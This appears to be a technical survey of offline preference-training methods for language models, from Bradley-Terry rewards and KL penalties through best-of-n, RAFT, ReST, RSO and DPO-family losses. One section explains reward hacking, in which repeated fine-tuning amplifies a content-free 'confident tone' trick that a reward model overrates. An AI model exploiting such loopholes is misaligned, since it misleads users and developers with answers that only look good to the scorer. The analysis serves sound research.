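# Comparing offline preference optimisation methods for language models, and the LLM and human raters that judge them

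## The methods, the data and the raters

Offline preference optimisation methods train a language model on answers that people or other models judged before training began. The model does not generate new answers for judging during training. Some methods teach the model to imitate the best answers. Others take a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Developers use both kinds to turn raw language models into assistants. The many published comparisons between these methods are hard to interpret without knowing what data each model learned from and who or what scored the results.

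### From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, it processes a large body of writing and learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it continues bad text as readily as good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise the common programming mistakes in its training data but write code like the rarer skilled programmer.

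Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first correction. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to give those answers high probability. This works well for format and style, but SFT treats the one answer it is given as the target, and a poem or a cover letter has no single right version. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for training on preferences in open-ended writing. Rafailov and colleagues say that comparisons between answers are also often easier to collect than expert answers.

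Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model generates both answers and a person marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for an answer instead of a next token. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

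### Turning choices into scores

A person who picks answer A over answer B has not given either of them a score. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the missing link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B to the same prompt score 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

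The Bradley-Terry model's assumption is convenient, but people violate it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, point to cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to raters who want different things. Disagreement between raters seems the more serious problem when comparing assistants. A 73% preference for A may mean that every rater leans mildly towards A, or that 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest never do, and the model assigns the same scores in both cases.

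A reward model is also reliable only near the kind of answers it learned from. A language model that chases its score without limit will drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, developers keep a reference model, a frozen copy (usually of the SFT model) from which the trained model should not stray far. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the straying. Take the answers that the trained model writes, work out how much more probable each one is under the trained model than under the reference, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The standard objective is to maximise

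average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of straying.

A toy case shows the trade. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Its average reward is 1.5 and its divergence from itself is 0. A model that gives the better answer 90% of the time earns 1.9 but diverges by 0.37, so at β = 1 it nets 1.53, barely worth the move. The best choice at that β is a milder shift, to 73%, which nets 1.62. Lower β to 0.1, and the optimum gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time. (The 73% matches the Bradley-Terry figure for the same two rewards, and that is no coincidence: direct preference optimisation exploits the link between the two formulas.)

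### Offline and online training

PPO is an online method, meaning that the model keeps writing new answers as it learns, and each update depends on their scores. An offline method trains on a dataset fixed before training starts. The answers in that dataset may come from the SFT model itself, from other models or from people.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest offline method. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and runs ordinary SFT on only the best. The score can come from a reward model or from a check on correctness. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, the developers sampled four attempts per query and required the final answer to pass an automatic check, among other filters. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call the method standard for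 training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. On software-repair tasks, it means dropping every attempt whose patch fails the tests. They point out that on hard tasks this discards a large share of the data, parts of which may be right.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the worse answers as well as the better ones. It trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scoring each answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the objective above, so β still controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

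DPO's appeal was practical. PPO normally involves four models: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers can halve peak memory by running the reference model over the dataset once and storing its probabilities. PPO also had a reputation for instability, and Raheja and Pochhi stress how much careful tuning it takes. Still, DPO was slightly harder to use than its reputation suggested. Lambert says users needed some time after its release in May 2023 to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

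Offline training also saves the large amount of compute needed to generate answers during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on an open family of models, gives figures for online reinforcement learning. Generating answers took about five times as much compute as updating the model for the 32-billion-parameter version, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion one. Those models write reasoning traces that average more than 10,000 tokens, so the ratio should be smaller for short chat answers. Other teams can also download a fixed dataset and use it with models other than the one it was made for. A researcher can train with several methods on identical pairs, which makes controlled comparison possible.

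With offline methods, the model learns only from the answers in the dataset. If no pair includes a certain kind of good answer, training does not steer the model towards it, whereas during online training the model may generate such an answer and have it reinforced. Online DPO is a compromise that keeps the DPO loss but builds each pair from answers the current model has just written. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, compares offline and online DPO from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, the SFT model scored 80.2, offline DPO 80.0 and online DPO 86.1. On Multi-IF, a related test, the respective scores were 74.0, 77.2 and 81.4.

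That is a sizeable gap, but the offline and online setups differed in more than the timing of the data. The offline answers came from a pool of 24 other models, and a large LLM scored them on four qualities. The online answers came from the model itself, and a smaller LLM scored them on helpfulness alone. Comparing the online setup with a fixed set of the model's own answers, scored by the same smaller LLM, would have better isolated the effect of timing.

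### Datasets that recur

Four datasets turn up again and again in the comparisons, and they differ most in where the judgement comes from.

Reddit TL;DR consists of forum posts whose authors added a short summary under the label "too long; didn't read". For preference training, researchers paired different summaries of the same post and paid people to pick the better one. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues are conversations between crowdworkers and a language model, each ending in two candidate replies. In the helpful part, workers chose the more useful reply. In the harmless part, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the less harmful reply counts as preferred. Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on tasks that included summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

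UltraFeedback has no human raters. Its makers collected prompts from many sources, gathered answers from a range of models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers turn the scores into preference pairs. This method makes the data cheap and broad, but it also means that a model trained on UltraFeedback learns an LLM's preferences before another LLM judges it. The dataset is still used, at least as a source of prompts. Ettinger and colleagues took 32,778 of the 200,000 prompts in their DPO set from it and generated new answers.

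GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a number. It contains no preferences, so researchers make pairs by sampling solutions from a model and matching a correct one with an incorrect one. The test has become easy. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small model from the chipmaker AMD that scored 81.5% on GSM8K before any SFT or preference training, which leaves little room for post-training methods to differ.

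### Four ways to score a trained model

A reward model is the cheapest scorer and can grade thousands of answers quickly. But if it also supplied the training signal, a high score may only mean that the language model has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Raheja and Pochhi describe the typical pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing as the trained model moves away from the reference, while true quality peaks and then falls. Careful experiments therefore use a separate and usually larger reward model for evaluation. Researchers call its score the gold reward and the training score the proxy reward. The gold reward is still a model's estimate of quality, but the trained model had no chance to exploit it directly.

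An LLM rater, or LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess answers. It may compare two answers or grade one at a time. The Apertus developers used grading to build their offline pairs. Their judge assigned a probability to each rating from one to five, and the developers used the probability-weighted average as the score. LLM raters are fast and can apply a written standard to any subject, but they have biases, such as favouring long answers.

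Preference optimisation is meant to serve the preferences of human raters. Their ratings are slow and costly to collect, so studies that use them tend to be small. Raters also disagree with each other, and a crowdworker with a few minutes may miss an error in a proof or a medical answer.

Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the answer. Ettinger and colleagues used algebra software to compare mathematical answers with a reference solution, ran code against test cases, and used small programs to check that responses obeyed the constraints in the prompt. Style does not affect these checks, but they test only what their rules cover, so a correct final number passes even when the reasoning is faulty.

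Comparisons between answers are usually summarised as a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. A model that wins on 300 of 500 prompts has a win rate of 60%, and 50% means parity with the comparison answers. The win rate depends on the comparison answers. Two models with win rates of 60% and 55% against the same weak comparison answers might tie or rank in the opposite order when compared directly. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the compared answers were equally long.

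Whether a training stage appears to improve a model can depend on the scorer. When Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO to their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM rater, rose from 69.1% to 78.6%. Its score on IFEval, which uses programs, fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on AlpacaEval 2 and declined on IFEval. These results are compatible because AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat and IFEval tests strict constraints, but readers of a paper that reported only one of them could reach a different conclusion about DPO.

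### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models still routinely use preference pairs. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical recipe, and the developers of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE applied the three in that order. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026) learned from over 200,000 pairs. To make these pairs, a frontier LLM criticised the model's answers and supplied preferred ones. The Index SLM developers built over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety.

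Ettinger and colleagues used DPO to improve reasoning, which earlier work mostly left to other methods. They took each chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and each rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, so no rater judged the individual pairs. Further SFT on the larger model's answers made their own model worse, but DPO on the pairs raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 72.5 and 83.5. Because the stages ran in sequence, their gains can't be used to rank the methods.

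Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE with DPO on the preference pairs published with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which at first made Instella-MoE worse. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the mechanism that balances the load between them was rerouting tokens during DPO. Turning that mechanism off cut the share of tokens whose top sub-network changed from 54% to 5%, and DPO then improved response quality while preserving reasoning. A developer who had stopped after the first run might have blamed the loss or the data.

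Other pipelines now use online DPO at the same stage. In *Ministral 3* (2026), it is the final alignment stage for the reasoning models, with a reward model scoring the answers. The Apertus developers used online DPO alone for preference optimisation of their 8-billion-parameter model, but on the 70-billion-parameter model it produced short, brittle answers until they added an offline DPO stage before it. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead uses SFT and reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each domain, then trains a single model to match the probabilities of all the specialists on answers it writes itself.

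## Fine-tuning on a model's best-scoring answers

One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning has four steps: sample n answers to each prompt, score them, keep the best and run SFT on those. A developer who stops after the third step and shows the user the top answer is doing best-of-n sampling. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that this leaves the model unchanged. Every reply then requires n generations. Fine-tuning moves the extra sampling into training, in the hope that the model's first attempt becomes about as good as the best of n attempts used to be.

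### Best-of-n cloning, RAFT and ReST

In best-of-n cloning, the one-round version, the developer samples n answers per prompt from the SFT model, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model on the results. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can make the model at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the SFT model.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats the round of sampling and training with the updated model, which raises the reward the model can reach. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers to each, and trained for two passes over the 2,048 highest-scoring answers. They stopped when the reward levelled off, which took 15 to 18 rounds with 8 answers per prompt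 and 10 to 12 with the larger samples. RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 answers per prompt, and larger samples brought modest further gains, to 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32.

ReST (reinforced self-training) keeps every answer that scores above a threshold. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the method into two loops. A Grow step samples a large batch of answers. Several Improve steps then fine-tune on that batch, raising the threshold each time so that the model trains on fewer and better answers. In their translation experiments, the thresholds rose from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Generating answers takes the most compute, and ReST reuses each batch for several rounds of training.

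The choice between ranking and a threshold affects how many answers each prompt contributes. Ranking takes one answer from every prompt, whereas a threshold may take dozens from an easy prompt and none from a hard one. Doubling all the rewards would not change which answers ranking selects. A threshold also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley-Terry scores are only comparable within one prompt. Gulcehre and colleagues used a metric that rates each translation on its own, so a common threshold made more sense for their task than it would for chat.

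Researchers disagree on whether to call these methods offline. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, classify RAFT and ReST as online because the model being trained generates the answers. But each round's dataset is fixed before training in that round starts. Best-of-n cloning is therefore clearly offline, while RAFT with many short rounds comes close to online training.

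### How far best-of-n moves from the reference

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if ties and repeated answers never occur, best-of-n sampling multiplies an answer's probability by n × p^(n−1), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

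The KL divergence from the reference is the average logarithm of that multiplier, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns. For those answers, the logarithm of p averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so even large samples move the output a limited distance.

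The formula is exact when outputs are continuous and there are no ties. Language models produce discrete text and can give the same answer more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound for these models. Earlier papers had often treated it as an equality. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance, the error at n = 16 is below 0.005 nats, which is negligible.

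The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when answers are short. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds log 2. Beirami and colleagues found the same overestimate in a real 9-billion-parameter model when they asked it for the capital of France. Papers that plotted reward against the formula therefore sometimes understated how well best-of-n performed, and never overstated it.

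Best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons against the reference model, or 94% for n = 16. This limit applies when the reward model that picked the answers also judges them, so a human rater could see a much smaller gain.

A threshold gives a slightly worse trade-off between divergence and win rate. If a share w of the reference model's answers passes, keeping only those gives a divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2, again assuming no ties. Setting w to 16% matches best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats, but the win rate is only 92%. But finding one passing answer takes about six attempts on average instead of 16, so a developer short of compute might reasonably prefer the threshold.

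Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n also maximises the usual objective, reward minus β times KL divergence, if log p replaces the reward and, again ignoring repeats, β equals 1/(n − 1). With this reward, choosing n = 16 is equivalent to choosing β = 1/15. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives a similar equivalence and shows that best-of-n achieves essentially the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence.

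All of this describes the best-of-n sampler, which a fine-tuned model only approximates, so the model's own divergence may exceed the bound. SFT on best-of-n answers minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises the model heavily for missing answers that best-of-n would give but only lightly for adding worse ones. On a summarisation task with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that training on this divergence alone produced answers that ranked lower on reward than training that also used the reverse divergence, which penalises the added answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) adds that the model can overfit to the finite pool of samples.

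Repeating the round also weakens the limit on divergence. If the model copies best-of-16 perfectly each time, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-256, for which the formula gives 4.5 nats, and three rounds are equivalent to best-of-4,096.

### The information in the rejected answers

For one prompt, the RAFT loss is −log π(best answer), where π is the probability under the model being trained. RAFT uses the other n − 1 answers only to determine which answer is best, so the size of the winner's lead over the runner-up does not change the training example.

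*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that the loss does not directly penalise an error the model keeps making in the rejected answers. Raising the winner's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers, because probabilities sum to one, but it does not single out the faulty ones. If all 16 answers share the error, the winner has it too, and training reinforces it. The method also discards most of the answers it generates. With ten samples for each of 100,000 prompts, a million generations yield 100,000 training examples.

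When a correctness check replaces the reward model, a prompt that the model never solves contributes no training examples. On prompts it sometimes solves, the wrong answers still carry information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's answers to such problems and found that the wrong ones differ in frequency and in kind. Some reflect unstable reasoning and others a persistent misconception. A filter that keeps only correct answers discards both without distinguishing them.

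Developers can recover some of this information while still using SFT. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours queries on which the retained attempts agree on the final answer, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. It then uses the resulting set of about a million examples to retrain from a clean pretrained checkpoint.

A more direct fix is to change the loss. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a variant that adds a weighted term that lowers the log probability of every answer except the best. The method is then no longer pure imitation and starts to resemble losses such as DPO.

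### Selecting for the reward model's mistakes

A reward model's score is partly quality and partly error, and picking the highest-scoring answer selects for both. Suppose quality and error vary independently among a model's answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer of 16 will score about 2.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above average, so the score overstates the real gain by a factor of two.

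Loopholes in the reward model are a worse problem because repeated fine-tuning can amplify them. Suppose 1 answer in 200 uses a trick, perhaps a confident tone with no content, that the reward model rates above everything else. With n = 16, about 8% of prompts will have at least one such answer in the sample, and one will be selected each time. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected answers faithfully, the model will then use the trick 8% of the time. A second round raises that to 72%, and a third to nearly 100%. The reward scores would rise throughout, so they would give no sign of the problem.

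Gulcehre and colleagues saw a milder version of this. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. Human raters preferred every ReST variant tested to the supervised model, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. A single Grow step got the best human scores, even though further Grow steps kept increasing the reward. The researchers suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the trained model moves further from its starting point, which would fit the arithmetic above.

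Dong and colleagues are more optimistic about RAFT. They argue that ranking makes it less sensitive to noise in the reward, and that developers can spot reward hacking by reading the selected answers before training on them. The second point seems right and is an advantage over PPO, provided developers read the answers. As an optional safeguard, RAFT can subtract β times the log ratio between the current and initial models' probabilities from each reward before ranking. In their tests with n = 8, the strongest penalty kept the model closer to its starting point and cut the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

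### Statistical rejection sampling

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it refers to a way of drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The method draws from an easier distribution and keeps each draw with a carefully chosen probability. Keeping the top answer is also called rejection sampling, but it omits this probabilistic step. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) restore the step in a method called RSO, described in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

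Their target is the model that maximises average reward minus β times KL divergence. That model has a known form:

target(y) = SFT(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here SFT(y) is the probability that the SFT model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, so it is impractical to sample from the target by computing its probabilities.

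Rejection sampling avoids the problem. Draw an answer from the SFT model and compare how likely it is under the target and under the SFT model. The ratio is exp(r/β)/Z. Dividing by the largest value the ratio can take, exp(r_max/β)/Z, turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and Z cancels:

acceptance probability = exp((r − r_max)/β)

The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if the number is smaller than this probability. An answer's chance of being generated and accepted is then proportional to SFT(y) × exp(r/β), which is the target up to a constant. The accepted answers therefore follow the target distribution, even though the SFT model generated all of them.

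In this example, four candidates have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. In RSO, the reward comes from a model that compares each answer with a randomly chosen baseline answer from the SFT model. The baseline answer has a reward of 0. The second column shows each reward converted with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Reward | Chance of beating the baseline | Acceptance at β = 0.5 | Acceptance at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
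| 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.67 |

If the SFT model gave these four answers equally often, the best one would make up 66% of accepted draws at β = 0.5 but only 29% at β = 5.

As β approaches 0, the acceptance probability of every answer below the maximum reward falls to 0, so only the top answer is accepted. Removing that answer and repeating with the next-highest reward as the new maximum gives ordinary top-k selection. As β approaches infinity, every acceptance probability approaches 1, and the accepted set is a sample from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model and advise a small value only when the reward model is accurate and robust.

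The number of candidates limits how far top-k selection can move from the SFT model, so "Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" goes too far in saying that it uses no regularisation at all. The best of 64 answers diverges from the SFT model by at most 3.17 nats, however small β is. RSO's advantage is that developers can use β to set the balance between reward and closeness to the SFT model directly, whereas with best-of-n they can adjust it only by changing n.

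Liu and colleagues adapted the textbook rule by sampling 64 candidates per prompt and keeping 8, usually with β = 0.5. Since nobody knows the highest reward among all possible answers, they set r_max to the highest among the candidates. The algorithm applies the acceptance rule to each candidate, removes those it accepts, recalculates r_max from the remainder and repeats until it has 8. The top-scoring candidate in each pass has an acceptance probability of 1, so the procedure always finishes. Without the recalculation, a small β would waste a great many candidates. At β = 0.05, the answer with reward 1.5 in the table would have an acceptance probability of about 1 in 22,000. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which states the same rule for image generators, says developers use best-of-n instead because acceptance rates are so low.

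RSO groups the 8 accepted answers into pairs, has the reward model label the better one in each, and trains with a pairwise loss such as DPO's instead of imitating the answers. (RS-DPO also builds pairs from sampled answers, but selects them by the size of the reward gap.) The argument for sampling this way is that a model meant to approximate the target should learn from comparisons between answers the target would give. The Bradley-Terry formula holds for pairs from any source, so this argument is best read as one about using limited data well. In the paper's experiments, RSO models beat models trained with DPO on the original human pairs.

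### What the derivations assume

The proof that RSO samples from its target holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, how closely the samples match the target depends on whether the SFT model ever writes the answers that the target favours. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) offers some reassurance, proving that a related sampler's divergence from the same kind of target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The number of answers the developer keeps also matters, since keeping all four candidates in the table would give the same set at every β.

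The larger assumption is that the reward model is accurate. The target distribution depends on the learned reward, so if that reward is faulty, even perfect sampling draws from the wrong distribution. Reward errors do more damage when β is small. Overrating an answer by 1 point, while leaving r_max unchanged, multiplies its acceptance probability by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 1.2 at β = 5. If the reward model wrongly gave the worst answer in the table 2 points, that answer's acceptance probability at β = 0.5 would rise from 2% to 100%.

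The reward model in RSO agreed with held-out human choices 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue. These figures are better than they look, because people disagree with each other and no model could reach 100%. But they were measured on pairs of answers written by various models, whereas RSO uses the reward model to choose among 64 answers from a single model. The differences between those answers may well be smaller and harder to judge.

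Tuning β does not necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues compared values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found that 0.5 gave the best proxy reward, but a comparison by proxy reward would not detect the reward model's own errors.

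## Losses that learn directly from preference pairs

RSO samples its training answers to match the distribution of answers from the model that best balances reward and KL divergence. DPO targets the same model but needs neither the sampling nor a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss in four algebraic steps. In one step a term cancels, which makes DPO practical but also lets the chosen answer become less likely during training.

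### Deriving the DPO loss

Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The first step is to find the model that maximises it, which is RSO's target with the reference model in place of the SFT model:

target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

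Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ target)

Only the second term depends on the model in training, and it is largest when that model matches the target exactly.

The second step solves the target formula for the reward:

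r(y) = β log(target(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

As in RSO, Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the third step subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's, and Z cancels.

The fourth step puts the model in training in place of the unknown target and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Let s(y) be the log-ratio log(π(y)/ref(y)), and let σ(z) be the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss for one pair is then

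DPO loss = −log σ(β × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

The algebra holds in the earlier toy case, where the two answers have rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 1. The best model gave the better answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference. The log-ratios for the two answers are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, the gap between the rewards. Adding log Z, which is 1.62, to each log-ratio gives the rewards, 2 and 1.

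Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards written as log-ratios can reproduce the predicted choices and best model of any reward function. This is because reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt agree on both, and every family of such functions includes one with the log-ratio form. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when raters violate the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

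These results concern the best possible model, which training may not reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest reward gain available at a given KL divergence. This gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions (in the toy case, the sum is 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23). In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, models trained with DPO fell well short of this limit, while best-of-n sampling came close. PPO, an online method, also fell short, so offline data can't be the whole explanation.

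DPO needs preference pairs and a reference model, ideally the one that wrote the answers. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

### One pair at β = 0.1

Suppose training has raised the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and lowered the rejected answer's to −3. The model now gives the chosen answer 7.4 times as often as the reference does, and the rejected one a twentieth as often. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.5. This implies a 62% chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer. The loss is 0.474, down from 0.693 before training.

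If the log-ratios are −4 and −9 instead, the gap is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, but the model is 55 times less likely to give the answer raters preferred than it was at the start.

This follows from the third step of the derivation. Once Z cancels, adding the same number to both log-ratios does not change the loss. If only two answers were possible, the log-ratios could not shift together like this, because the probabilities must sum to one. But a language model can give countless other answers, so the probabilities of both answers in the pair can fall while those of other answers rise. The pair contains no information about whether those other answers are any good.

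In each DPO update, one term pushes the chosen answer's log probability up and another pushes the rejected answer's down. Their combined effect can still lower both log probabilities. The two terms share a weight that shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. At a gap of 5, the weight is still 76% of its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

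### Five other losses

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) appeared in the same month as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, wanted to avoid PPO's memory costs and difficult tuning, and to reuse feedback that people had given on other models' answers. The loss is

SLiC loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(SFT answer)

The first term is a hinge loss that falls to zero once the chosen answer's log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second is the ordinary SFT loss, weighted by λ. It replaces the KL penalty and removes the need to keep a second copy of the model. Besides pairs, the method needs a text to imitate, which can be a human-written answer or the best of the model's own samples. The pairs can come from a human dataset or from samples that a trained ranking model has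 compared.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the same data as DPO but replaces the logistic curve with a square:

IPO loss = (s(chosen) − s(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the model near the reference even when the labels are unanimous. At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so both versions of the worked pair already have zero loss. Widening the gap further would raise IPO's loss, whereas DPO's would keep falling. One drawback is that IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO therefore pushes hard on pairs whose true difference in quality is small and weakens the signal from pairs whose difference is large.

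KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) dispenses with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, the psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more keenly. KTO scores each answer on its own:

KTO loss for a good answer = λ_good × [1 − σ(β × (s(y) − z))]

KTO loss for a bad answer = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β × (z − s(y)))]

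The reference point z estimates the current KL divergence from the reference model. Sampling fresh answers to measure it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, average the log-ratios and replace a negative average with zero. If training raises the log-ratios of all answers indiscriminately, z rises too and the loss does not improve.

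KTO's data can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, and the two need not be equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights λ_good and λ_bad so that the total weight of the good answers is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for every good one and λ_bad is 1, then λ_good would be 10 to 15.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) returns to pairs but drops the reference model:

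SimPO loss = −log σ(β × [log π(chosen)/length − log π(rejected)/length] − γ)

Here each log probability is divided by the answer's length in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer must lead. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that DPO trains the wrong quantity, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. When they checked a model trained with DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains that average directly. Its β is on a different scale from DPO's, and values of 2 to 2.5 work well with a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. The formula does not keep the model near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data.

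ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also needs no reference model, and it merges preference training with SFT. Let p be an answer's probability per token, the exponential of its average log probability:

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

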